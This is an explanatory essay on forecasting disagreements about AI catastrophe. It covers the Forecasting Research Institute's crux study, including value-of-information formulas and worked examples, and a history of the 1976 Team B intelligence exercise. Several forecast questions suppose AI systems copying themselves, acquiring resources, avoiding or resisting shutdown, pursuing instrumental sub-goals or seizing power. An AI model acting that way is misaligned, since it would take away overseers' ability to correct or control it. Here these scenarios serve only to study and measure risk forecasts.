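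The concerned participants also disagreed about what a positive answer would mean. Some thought it would show that dangerous AI was coming sooner. Others would be reassured that evaluators could catch such abilities by 2030, and a few thought the two effects might cancel out. One sceptic, whom the institute calls James, pointed out that an AI might only just have the three abilities, and that the discovery would probably make people work harder on safeguards.

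Another question that would narrow the gap was whether the computing power needed to match the best existing results in a major field of AI would fall a hundredfold within one month. Nearly everyone agreed that such a fall would be a bad sign, because it would suggest that AI had learned to improve itself. This question ranked well behind the METR question and, like it, would narrow the gap mainly if the event did not happen.

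Some favourite topics of public argument turned out to be useless as cruxes. Six questions had no value at all for the median person in either group. They asked whether:

- US growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030;
- AI alone would write five review articles in well-regarded journals and five apps that reached Apple's top ten;
- AI would become a partisan issue in the United States;
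- the US government would require tests of AI systems before their release;
- researchers would publish at least four peer-reviewed examples of AI models pursuing the sub-goals that instrumental convergence predicts;
- at least 40% of a panel of biologists, neuroscientists, anthropologists and complexity researchers would agree that most sufficiently intelligent agents pursue such sub-goals.

Several people dismissed the growth question because America had grown about that fast in the 1980s and 1990s without AI. The last two questions probably failed because of their wording, since instrumental convergence itself mattered to both sides. One concerned participant would hardly react to published examples because they seemed easy to produce. Another objected that the answer depended on who decided what counted as an example. Participants spent at most ten minutes on each of these questions,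 so their zeros are rough estimates.

### Why one side's cruxes seldom moved the other

Apart from the METR question, the events that mattered most to one group tended to have little effect on the other's forecasts. Concerned participants cared about progress on alignment and what alignment researchers thought of it. A theoretical solution that most careful people accepted would cut their median forecast from 25% to 2%. It would not change the forecast of the median sceptic, who had never believed that misaligned AI was likely to kill everyone. Sceptics wanted to know whether anyone was developing technology that could wipe out humanity, and whether an AI had been caught seizing power. The development of such technology would not change the median concerned participant's forecast, presumably because they already assumed that a far superior AI would find some method.

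For each group, the most informative question resolving before 2030 was whether experts of its own kind would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that this is mere deference, because if people whose judgment you trust have become alarmed by 2030, something alarming has probably happened. But the sceptics didn't trust alignment researchers in the same way. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered said their forecasts would stay the same even if three of five leading researchers halved their estimates. One sceptic, "Gus", said of the researchers, "They seem to think very differently to me".

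That question would therefore be expected to push the two groups further apart. For example, "Riley", a concerned participant, starts at 30%, and "Claire", a sceptic, starts at 0.0000001%. If the researchers become less worried, Riley drops to 15% and the gap halves. But Riley thinks this has only a 20% chance of happening, and otherwise rises to about 34%. Claire does not move either way. The gap would most likely widen slightly, simply because a few well-known people kept their opinions.

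The sceptics' near-certainty also limited how much they could expect any crux to change their forecasts. A sceptic who puts catastrophe at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of ending up above 1%, because a tenth of 1% is already 0.1%. The 70 years between 2030 and 2100 were another obstacle, since much could happen in them that no event before 2030 would foreshadow.

A clearly important event could still fail as a crux if people disagreed about what it meant. One of the four hour-long questions, with a longer time horizon, was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The median concerned participant thought this 43% likely and the median sceptic 2%, and every sceptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. But both camps were split over what such growth would mean. Ten of the 22 participants said it would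 make them more worried about catastrophe, eight said less worried, and four said it would make no difference. Some took explosive growth as a sign that people had learned to control very powerful AI, and others as a sign of how powerful it had become.

### A longer view

The third explanation, that the groups disagreed more about the distant future than about the next few years, is better supported. Both sides expected powerful AI by 2100. The institute defined this as AI that outperforms people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work. The median sceptic gave it a 90% chance and the median concerned participant 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045, and the median sceptic said 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics said never.

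Sceptics gave several reasons for the four-century delay. The last few per cent of tasks might take a long time to automate, as they have with self-driving cars. An AI that could out-think people would still need to act in the physical world, and robots lag behind. Society might also decide not to use what it had built. The median sceptic gave a 20.4% chance that by 2100 people would have developed powerful AI but not widely deployed it, because of cost, a collective decision or something else; the median concerned participant gave 4%. The concerned group thought that an AI as capable as a person would soon speed up AI research, and that it would not need robots because it could work through computer systems or get people to act for it.

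The two sides sounded much more alike when the institute asked about a wider set of disasters over a thousand years. The set included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average human well-being to below four out of ten, whether from misuse of AI or from AI that escaped its makers' intentions. The median forecasts were:

| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
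| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None of these disasters by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

The sceptics put the chance of at least one such disaster in the next thousand years at about 30%, and the concerned group put it at about 40%. (The sceptics' figures for the separate periods add up to more than 30% because each is a separate median.) The concerned group placed nearly all of the risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole period.

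It is easy to make too much of the similarity between 30% and 40%, because nobody has a record of forecasting a thousand years ahead, and two people who agree about the year 3023 may still disagree about whether a government should act next year. The first row is more useful. On the strict definition of catastrophe, the concerned group's median forecast at the end of the project was more than 160 times the sceptics' median, but on the wider definition it was less than five times as high. In percentage points, however, the gap between their forecasts for the period before 2100 was larger on the wider definition, at 27 points rather than 20. Whether the wider definition brings the two sides closer therefore depends on whether the gap is measured as a ratio or in percentage points.

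### Different ideas of good evidence

The final explanation was that the dispute is only partly about AI. Sceptics usually began from the observation that the world changes slowly and that detailed stories about the future seldom come true. They multiplied the probabilities of the many steps that would have to go wrong before everyone died and got a tiny number. Concerned participants usually began from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived, multiplied the probabilities of the steps that would have to go right, and got a small chance of survival. "Teshi", a concerned participant, called the first approach "default-success" and the second "default-failure".

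Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary: that AI would wipe out humans, who have survived for hundreds of thousands of years, or that humans would continue to live safely alongside something much more intelligent.

This explanation fits what happened with the cruxes. A new fact can settle a factual disagreement, but more long theoretical arguments will change little when people disagree about whether such arguments count as evidence at all. The sceptics did keep asking for real demonstrations. But Rosenberg and colleagues reached this explanation by reading the discussions and picking out themes, which is weaker support than they had for the other three, and they say they do not know why people reason in these different ways. "Worldview" may also be partly a label for whatever disagreement the other explanations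 don't account for.

### Objections

The concerned participants worked less than half as long as the sceptics, which might mean that they never gave the other side a proper hearing. The institute answers that everyone could choose their own hours, and that the sceptics had extra reading and seminars. It also wonders whether the sceptics were more conscientious, as they met deadlines and answered emails more reliably. But the extra material was a course in the case for concern, with guest speakers, and the institute describes no matching course for the concerned group in the case for doubt. That group may have had less need of one, as most people know that doomsday predictions tend to fail. But if sceptics have good technical arguments against AI risk, this design was not the best way to bring those arguments out.

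Another complaint is that the funder's own staff recommended or approved concerned experts, and that many names came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. In the 2022 tournament, about 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The institute can fairly reply that critics of the tournament had asked for people who could argue the case for AI risk well, and that Open Philanthropy knew where to find them. That was a sensible way to test whether good advocates can persuade sceptics. It is less useful for explaining why experts in general disagree with superforecasters, because one community's habits of thought could easily be mistaken for those of experts, and with 11 people a side, no analysis could separate the two.

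The definition of catastrophe also drew criticism. One reader who commented on the institute's summary found the focus on extinction confusing and possibly misleading. This reader thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general, but otherwise gave much the same probabilities as the concerned group. The reader also asked whether AI would have "displaced" humans if people chose to follow the advice of AI systems that served them well, or if they gradually merged with AI. The dates 2045 and 2450 are hard to interpret without an answer.

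The institute had partly anticipated the first point by also asking how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median forecasts were 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the sceptics. The sceptics' figure was ten times their starting forecast for existential catastrophe, so the strict definition did exaggerate the dispute, but a large gap remained. Less extreme questions have since produced more agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, found that both experts and superforecasters thought a major AI-driven harm event was more likely than not by 2050.

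The most serious doubts are about the conditional forecasts, which the whole ranking of cruxes depends on. One question was about two separate events in which AI would kill large and growing numbers of people by 2030. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said such events would raise the chance of catastrophe to 37%. When the institute asked again and allowed about an hour, the median answer was 17%, which is lower than the forecast without any such events. One person gave 90% and another 6%.

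Participants also seemed to misjudge what would change their minds. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would hardly affect their forecasts, but three of them lowered their forecasts during the project because politicians had begun to pay attention to AI. Participants may also have interpreted the same question differently. When asked to suppose that an AI had resisted being shut down, a concerned participant might have imagined a system defying governments, while a sceptic might have imagined a minor laboratory incident that only technically met the criteria. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge these problems and add that, after allowing for chance, they can't reliably rank most of their cruxes against one another.

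The same ambiguity would affect any use of such forecasts in the argument over an American slowdown. The median concerned participant put the chance of catastrophe at 25%, but at 9% if there were an enforced international pause. Most participants seem to have answered by imagining a world in which governments had agreed to a pause, where leaders already take the danger seriously and rivals already cooperate. The 9% therefore doesn't show how much a pause itself would reduce the risk, and a forecast of China's position "if America slows down" could mislead in the same way.

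### What the first answers show

In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a review of 38 tournament questions that now have answers. Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate, and both groups did much better than educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters from neither group beat two very simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that existing trends would continue.

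On AI, both groups had expected too little, and the superforecasters were further out. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each had assigned to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
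| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

In 2022 the superforecasters expected the Olympiad gold in 2035 and the experts in 2030, both too late. Both groups expected too much, however, of machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air. These captured about 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts were closer on AI but further off on carbon capture, which suggests that they may expect more of new technology in general, and that their AI forecasts were closer because AI happened to advance quickly.

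The AI results count somewhat against the sceptics of 2023, whose case rested partly on the view that AI would develop slowly. They don't settle the dispute, because both sides already expected powerful AI this century and differed mainly over whether it would kill people. The experts in the review are also not the same people as the concerned group. The institute found a correlation close to zero between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their beliefs about long-term risk, including extinction.

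That is discouraging for anyone who hoped to learn whom to believe about 2100 by waiting a few years. A longer wait might work better. The next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%. Most of the cruxes from the 2023 project also resolve that year. The METR question stays open until 31 December 2030 unless evaluators reach a positive conclusion sooner. Finding that a model could replicate itself and acquire resources would not be enough for a yes if its developers could still switch it off.

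## How can one tell whether a question would narrow a disagreement?

A question is likely to narrow a disagreement if two people give very different odds on the answer but would draw similar conclusions from it. Organisers can check this beforehand by asking each person for three probabilities: that the disputed outcome will happen, that the crux (the event the question is about) will happen, and that the disputed outcome will happen if the crux does. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated both of its measures, value of information and value of discrimination, from probabilities like these.

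### The consistency rule

The three numbers determine a fourth, the probability of the disputed outcome if the crux does not happen. Let p be a person's current forecast, c the chance they give the crux, p₁ their forecast if it happens and p₀ their forecast if it does not. Then:

p = c × p₁ + (1 − c) × p₀

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% and the chance that a crux event happens at 20%. This person's forecast of catastrophe would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it did not. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, the two forecasts average to the original 25% (0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7%).

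The rule means that anyone who expects to become more worried on average should already have raised their forecast. One sceptic in the project realised this after a call. They saw a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards, so they decided to multiply the forecast by ten.

People can easily break the rule by accident. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that Alice's meeting ends by 5:30, and a 50% chance that she leaves work on time if it does. Her overall chance of leaving on time must then be at least 5%, so an estimate of 1% would be inconsistent. The institute checked 647 sets of forecasts for such errors and asked people to correct them. It dropped six sets that remained inconsistent and seven more that implied complete certainty, about 2% in total.

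However, the institute calculated p₀ from the other three numbers instead of asking participants for it. A participant who had thought directly about the crux not happening might have given a different answer.

### Value of information

A person's expected change of forecast is always zero, since the possible rises and falls cancel out. A useful measure therefore has to count movement in either direction. Rosenberg and colleagues use this one:

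VOI = c × K(p₁, p) + (1 − c) × K(p₀, p)

K(x, y) = x log(x/y) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − y))

K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are. The log score grades forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. If x is the right probability, K(x, y) is how much a forecaster's log score would improve on average by switching from y to x. The value of information is the improvement in this score that a person expects from learning the answer to the crux.

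In an example from the institute, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She gives a 35% chance that AI systems will copy themselves and avoid shutdown by 2030. If they do, her forecast of catastrophe rises to 28%, and if they don't, it falls to 15.7%. With base-10 logarithms, K is about 0.0080 for the rise and 0.0027 for the fall. The average, weighted by 35% and 65%, is 0.0045.

That number is hard to interpret by itself, so the institute divides it by the most Alice could learn from any question, which is the value of knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. For someone who puts the probability at 20%, this maximum is 0.217, so the crux offers Alice about 2% of it. That is similar to the median for the questions that ranked highest among the concerned participants.

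Dividing by the maximum matters most for people with very low forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure partly because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than a move from 15% to 18%. But K is still about nine times larger for the second move. The first move counts for more only as a share of the maximum, at about 5% compared with 0.8% for the second.

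### Value of discrimination

To see whether an answer would bring two people together, the institute compares their disagreement now with the disagreement it expects afterwards. If their forecasts are a and b, with the same small numbers as before for the two outcomes of the crux, then:

VOD = D(a, b) − [m × D(a₁, b₁) + (1 − m) × D(a₀, b₀)]

D(a, b) = K(a, b) + K(b, a)

D is the sum of what each person would gain by adopting the other's forecast if the other were right. If D is positive, the institute expects the two to disagree less once they know the answer, and if it is negative, to disagree more.

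The two people usually give the crux different probabilities, so the formula uses a compromise probability, m. To calculate m, the institute converts each person's probability to odds, multiplies the two odds, takes the square root, and converts the result back to a probability.

The institute illustrated the effect of its best shared crux, the METR question about dangerous capabilities, with the median pair, "Blake", a sceptic, and "Yael", a concerned participant:

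| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the crux | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe, current forecast | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Catastrophe if the crux happens | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Their compromise probability for the crux is 22.17%. A positive finding would push them further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake would barely react. But the absence of one is more likely and would bring Yael closer to Blake. On balance, the logarithmic measure of their disagreement falls by 5.35%.

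Rosenberg and colleagues express this as a reduction from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, a decrease of 5.35%. Averaging the two possible gaps in percentage points, with the same weights, gives about 21.7. The difference is unimportant here, but it shows that 21.48 was converted from the logarithmic scale rather than calculated as an average of the gaps.

A bigger worry is that the whole improvement depends on Yael's 19.4%, one of the numbers the institute calculated without asking. If Yael would stay at 22% after years without a positive finding, the question would not narrow the gap.

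### An invented dispute over export controls

Suppose a supporter of American chip controls thinks there is a 60% chance that the best Chinese model will trail the best American one by nine months or more at the end of 2028, and a critic thinks there is a 15% chance. As a possible crux, they consider whether Chinese chip output will stay below a set level in 2027.

| | Supporter | Critic | Gap in percentage points |
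|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that output stays below the level | 70% | 30% | |
| Nine-month lag, current forecast | 60% | 15% | 45 |
| Nine-month lag if output stays below | 75% | 36% | 39 |
| Nine-month lag if it does not | 25% | 6% | 19 |

Both sets of forecasts satisfy the consistency rule. The supporter's odds on low output are 7 to 3 and the critic's are 3 to 7, so the compromise probability is 50%. The expected gap is halfway between 39 and 19 points, or 29. This question is a much better crux than any from the 2023 project.

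The question works because each side expects the other's forecast to move toward their own. The supporter expects their own forecast to average 60%, as the rule requires. But they think low output is likely, so they expect the critic's forecast to rise from 15% to 27% on average. The critic thinks low output is unlikely and expects the supporter's forecast to fall from 60% to 40% on average.

Now suppose that both give low output a 50% chance. The supporter would go to 80% if output stayed low and 40% if it did not, and the critic would go to 25% or 5%. The answer would still give the supporter about 13% of the information that knowing for certain whether the claim is true would give, and the critic about 10%. But the gap between them would be 55 points if output stayed low and 35 if it did not, which averages to 45, the same as the gap they started with.

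This is not a coincidence. When two people agree on the chance of a crux, the rule keeps each person's average forecast where it is now, so the difference between the averages cannot change either. If neither outcome reverses who is higher, the expected gap is the same as the current one. If an outcome does reverse them, the expected gap is larger. A question can therefore narrow the expected gap only if the two sides disagree about how likely it is. (On the institute's logarithmic scale, the example with 50% on both sides even counts as widening the disagreement, by about 17%.)

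For a question to narrow a disagreement, two people must disagree about the crux, and the one with the higher forecast must think the forecast-raising answer is more likely than the other person does. Riley and Claire, whom the question about alignment researchers would push apart, don't meet the second condition. Riley is more worried, but also gave a higher chance, 20% against Claire's 1%, that the researchers would become much less worried. By Riley's probabilities, the expected gap would stay at 30 points. The compromise formula widens the gap only because Claire's 1% lowers the probability of the reassuring answer. The institute's most divisive crux therefore reflects a disagreement over both how likely the researchers are to change their minds and whether their opinions matter.

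Another of the institute's made-up examples describes an almost perfect crux. One person puts the chance of extinction at 1% and another at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused an economic boom by 2030 and less than 1% if it did not. They disagree only about how likely the boom is, which the first puts at 1% and the second at 44%. Once they knew whether it had happened, they would agree almost completely about the chance of extinction.

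The Forecasting Research Institute doubts that a large disagreement is likely to have one good crux, because the two sides would already disagree less if such a question existed. That does not follow, since two people can have a very good crux and still disagree enormously, but such cases may be rare in practice. The METR question had the required difference in odds but did little to narrow the disagreement, because most participants would not have changed their forecasts much.

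Rosenberg and colleagues also looked at how far each group should expect the other to move. The METR question ranked eighth on the sceptics' list by median value of information, based on the sceptics' own probabilities for the event. Using the concerned group's probabilities instead moved it up to second and made its median value about 120 times higher. The institute suggests that such large differences are an opportunity for a bet.

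### Finding informative questions

Some ways of finding questions seem to produce more informative ones. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their minds on whether AI will cause human extinction, and turned the responses into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answer to each question would affect their own forecasts. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

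The most informative interview question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and an ineffectual response, had 6.34% of the maximum value of information, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question. The exact ratio is uncertain because there were only eight raters, and the study did not measure whether the questions would bring opponents closer to agreement. Interviews would be a sensible starting point for a dispute about China, but the organisers would still need to ask both sides for their odds.

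These estimates also assume that people know what will change their minds. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, used real forecasts to test a related skill in language models. Eight models each proposed cruxes for 293 questions on Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. The researchers compared the market's average price over the 24 hours before and after each crux resolved. Their formula measures the same quantity as the institute's, but uses observed changes instead of predicted ones. The best models did only slightly better than a baseline that picked moments at random.

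Models also seem poor at predicting what their own forecasts depend on, as Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* They asked models to name the factual questions on which their forecasts would differ, then had them make many separate forecasts of the same event. Before one college basketball game, a model suggested that free throws might be decisive, but its forecasts differed over how many turnovers one team had forced in an earlier game. In that test and in another about an airline's possible bankruptcy, the predicted cruxes matched the real ones less often than a random shuffle would.

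People may know themselves better than language models do, though some of the 2023 participants misjudged how much new AI policies would change their views. Reber and colleagues got better results by comparing finished forecasts and looking for the facts they differed on. Organisers could compare the written reasoning of a supporter and a critic of chip controls in the same way, and also ask them to name their own cruxes.

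### Overlapping cruxes

The reductions from different questions can't simply be added, because their answers overlap. If ten questions would each narrow a gap by 5%, it doesn't follow that together they would halve it. The institute's results include an extreme case, in which it asked the METR question twice with slightly different wording, once for a ten-minute forecast and once for an hour-long one. The median reductions in disagreement were 5.69% and 5.35%, but learning the same answer twice should not reduce disagreement by 11%.

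Less obvious overlaps cause the same problem. A positive answer to the METR question would make it more likely that AI can write and release better AI software. In the invented chip dispute, a count of chips leaving Chinese factories and a count of new chips in Chinese data centres would partly measure the same thing, so once the two sides knew the first count, the second might barely change their forecasts.

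Questions can also be more useful together than separately. Low Chinese chip output might matter a great deal if China couldn't import or smuggle plenty of chips, but little otherwise. To measure such interactions, organisers have to ask for forecasts under each combination of answers. Two yes-or-no questions have four combinations and five have 32, so this soon becomes impractical. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask about combinations, so they can't say how much the gap would shrink if all their questions resolved.

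### Conditional forecasts and causes

The forecasts about an enforced pause could not show how much the pause itself would reduce the risk. Every conditional forecast has this limit, because situations where an event happens may differ in other ways from those where it doesn't. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of new AI regulations, which might make AI safer but could also be a sign that AI had become alarming enough for politicians to act. So a forecaster could expect more risk if the regulations pass and still think the regulations help.

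Another invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that Washington is more likely to tighten chip controls if Chinese labs are catching up, and that a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that they are:

| | Labs are catching up | Labs are not catching up |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Washington tightens controls | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of a nine-month lag if it does | 30% | 80% |
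| Chance of a nine-month lag if it does not | 20% | 70% |

In both columns, tighter controls raise the chance of a nine-month lag by ten percentage points. But if Washington tightens them, there is an 80% chance that Chinese labs were already catching up, and the forecast for a nine-month lag is 40%. If it doesn't, the chance that they were catching up is only 20%, and the forecast is 60%. Someone who read the difference between the two forecasts as the effect of the policy would conclude that tighter controls help China, although this forecaster believes the opposite.

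The 40% and 60% figures are suitable for measuring a crux because they show what the forecaster would learn from Washington's decision, but they are the wrong basis for deciding whether to tighten controls. Two people with identical views may also appear to disagree if one answers based on the effect of the policy alone and the other on everything its adoption would reveal. The 2023 project's prompt allowed both readings.

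Better wording can reduce the problem. Organisers could specify the circumstances, for example by asking what would happen if Washington tightened controls when Chinese labs were six months behind. They could also specify a reason for the policy change that reveals little about China, such as a court striking down the existing controls on a technicality. Forecasts under such conditions come closer to estimating the controls' causal effect, but the conditions will seldom be met, so most of the forecasts could never be scored.

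## What happened when governments commissioned rival assessments of a threat?

Rival assessments have worked better on technical questions than on what a foreign government wants. In the Team B exercise of 1976, two of the three outside panels improved the official estimates of Soviet nuclear forces. The third panel assessed Soviet objectives. Its members already believed that the official estimates understated the Soviet threat, and most of its predictions that historians can now check were wrong.

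### Why the President's advisers wanted a second opinion

Every year the US intelligence agencies wrote a formal joint judgment, called a National Intelligence Estimate, on the Soviet Union's long-range nuclear forces. Admiral George Anderson chaired the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of prominent outsiders, including business executives and retired officers, who reviewed the agencies' work. Anderson explained in *Letter to Mr. President from George W. Anderson Jr. Admiral USN (Ret.)* (1975) that such estimates guided the Pentagon's plans for forces and research and helped set American positions in arms talks.

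According to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a chapter of the CIA's own history, the agencies had both greatly overestimated and greatly underestimated Soviet missile numbers. In December 1957 they estimated that the Soviet Union might have 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but it had four. In 1964 they expected 400 to 700 by mid-1970, but it had 1,371. They had assumed that Moscow would stop once it had enough missiles to deter an attack.

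The board was worried about the second kind of mistake. When its members met President Ford on 8 August 1975, John Foster told him that the latest estimate was misleading about how unlikely a Soviet first strike was (White House, 1975). Anderson proposed a "competitive analysis" by a second team. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, had told Ford that morning that the board was overdoing its criticism a bit, though he agreed that the estimates could improve, according to the notes to the State Department's *Intelligence and the Experiment in Competitive Analysis*.

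William Colby, who ran the CIA and oversaw the other intelligence agencies, resisted the plan. With the unanimous support of the agencies' chiefs, he suggested that the board first examine the estimate then in preparation, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978). The plan was narrower than the later exercise. The CIA's *Possible Revisions in the NIE Process* describes a group of officials and outsiders who would have estimated Soviet capabilities in two areas, but not Soviet objectives. In December, Colby told Anderson he worried that the President might get a "very erroneous impression" of the estimates' accuracy (*Briefing Notes Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Conflict Through the Mid 1980s*, 1975).

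The board studied the new estimate and found weaknesses in that too. The board's case became harder to resist when the CIA reviewed its own record on air defence, missile accuracy and Soviet objectives. In *Team B*, Pipes (1986) quotes the board's executive secretary, who thought the review so damning that Colby's successor, George H. W. Bush, had to agree to a second team. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the panel on objectives, so he is defending his own work.

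Pipes adds that the CIA had just raised its estimate of Soviet military spending from 6–8% of national output to 11–13%, which in his view made the threat look much larger. But in May 1976 Donald Rumsfeld, then defence secretary, told Ford that the CIA had underestimated how much the Soviets spent and overestimated how efficiently they spent it, so Soviet forces were no stronger than previously thought.

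### The rules

Bush approved the experiment on 26 May 1976, writing "let her fly!! OK" on a note from his staff. The CIA drafted the rules, and Cherne, the board's new chairman, sent them back to Bush under his own name. *Letter From the Chairman of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (Cherne)* contains them in full.

The agencies' analysts, the "A Team", would write the year's estimate as usual, while three "B Teams" would each take one issue that Bush would choose. The issues were missile accuracy, low-altitude air defence and Soviet strategic objectives. Both sides would have the same information and deadline. They would exchange drafts, meet to discuss them, revise them if they wished, and then comment in writing on each other's revised versions. Senior officials would receive the official estimate together with the B Teams' reports and both sets of comments.

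The meetings were meant to make each side defend its evidence before people who knew the subject equally well. Leo Cherne insisted twice that they were not for reaching compromise or consensus.

These are good rules for a debate, but they did not require each team to name evidence that would count against its own view, which Kahneman's protocol does require. They also did not require a range of opinion on each panel. Senior officials were to review the experiment afterwards, but nobody had the job of deciding which side was right.

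Accounts differ on who chose the members. The Senate committee found that the advisory board took an active part. Pipes insists that he picked his own team and that Bush approved it. He took only two people from the CIA's list of candidates, General John Vogt and Brigadier General Jasper Welch. He added people such as Paul Nitze, a former deputy defence secretary, Daniel Graham, who had just retired as head of the Pentagon's intelligence agency, and Paul Wolfowitz, a young official at the arms control agency. The CIA turned down two of his other suggestions.

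Intelligence officials wrote in a draft internal CIA review, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), that the B Team's members came "by design" from critics who strongly believed that Soviet aims were more threatening than most people recognised.

### A lawyer's brief

Cherne had described a neutral exercise in generating alternative explanations from fragmentary evidence. Pipes's panel, which most people mean by "Team B", understood its task differently. The excerpts from its report in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* begin with a mandate to find out whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet objectives were more ambitious and more threatening than the agencies believed. When Pipes asked officials whether he should judge between competing views or argue for one, they told him that if he disagreed with the estimate, he should make the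 strongest case he could.

At their first meeting, on 18 August, the members agreed to write a "lawyer's brief", according to the minutes in the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976). They also agreed that the estimates rested on unwarranted assumptions, for example that the Soviet military effort was basically defensive. Their library of documents would not be ready until 23 August, which lends some support to the later charge that they had made up their minds in advance. The timing does not prove the charge, because some members already knew the estimates well and two months of briefings and drafting followed.

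The members disagreed about how the threat worked, but they agreed that the agencies had played it down. On 8 September Graham argued that the Soviets were building forces to fight a war and got deterrence as a fringe benefit. Vogt replied that the Soviets would rather avoid war, and wanted forces so strong that America would hesitate to use nuclear weapons in defence of territory. Pipes recalls heated exchanges over the final part of the report, and for a while he expected separate majority and minority statements.

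Team B mainly accused the agencies' analysts of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. Most American strategists saw nuclear war as mutual suicide, so the analysts assumed that Moscow built missiles only to deter one. Team B blamed this on too much attention to "hard" data, such as satellite photographs, and too little to "soft" evidence, such as Soviet military writings. It concluded that Soviet leaders thought they could fight and win a nuclear war and were seeking superiority in every kind of force. It warned that the danger might reach a first peak between 1980 and 1983.

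Almost any Soviet behaviour could fit this theory, because aggression would confirm it and neither caution nor a treaty would count against it. Team B attributed Moscow's usual caution to an unfavourable balance of power, which left open the possibility that the Soviets might act boldly later. Team B also described arms control talks as another way of competing with the United States.

### The confrontation and the leaks

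The A Team and Team B met at CIA headquarters on 5 November. The A Team's leader let his junior staff open the discussion, and Pipes describes one analyst sitting with his mouth open, unable to answer a question. The Senate committee thought it was a mistake to send relatively junior specialists against "prestigious and articulate" opponents. The episode shows that Team B's members were better debaters, but that is little evidence that they were right about the Soviet Union.

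Pipes believes that the agencies then gave in. He writes that on 2 December he listened with disbelief as the A Team presented the advisory board with an estimate that agreed with his own in all essentials. The official responsible for that estimate replied in the same magazine, *Commentary*. He wrote that the agencies had grown more worried each year as evidence of the Soviet build-up accumulated, and that they had accepted some valid points from the B Teams without adopting their views.

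The estimate itself supports him, as it contains at least three opinions. In the main text, the CIA suggested that Soviet leaders hoped their forces would give them more freedom abroad. The military intelligence services dissented, seeing a Soviet programme to achieve world dominance. The State Department dissented in the opposite direction, doubting that Soviet leaders expected any gain large enough to change their behaviour. Garthoff thinks that Team B encouraged the military dissenters and made some of the CIA's language more cautious, but changed little else.

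By then the press had reported Team B's secret work, in The Boston Globe on 20 October and on the front page of The New York Times on 26 December. Jimmy Carter, who wanted a new arms treaty and a $5 billion cut in defence spending, was about to become president, so many people saw the exercise as an attempt to constrain him. Nobody has established who talked to the newspapers.

Team B's members had hoped for more orderly publicity, and on 2 December they discussed declassifying their report or writing articles that left out the secret material. Wolfowitz feared that selective leaks would distort and discredit the report. Something similar happened. Senator William Proxmire, for example, attacked Team B for claiming that the Soviet Union was already superior, when Team B had claimed that Moscow sought superiority.

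### The Senate's verdict

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published its findings in February 1978. It thought the board had been right to ask for outside criticism and wanted more of it. It found that the two technical panels had real exchanges with the agencies' analysts and "clearly made a constructive contribution". The discussions on Soviet objectives were more heated and settled less. The committee blamed this on the membership of the objectives panel, which it said represented "only one segment of the spectrum of opinion" and had therefore predetermined the outcome. It also complained that the panel had spent much of its time criticising old estimates, although the board and Bush had agreed that it would write alternatives to the new one.

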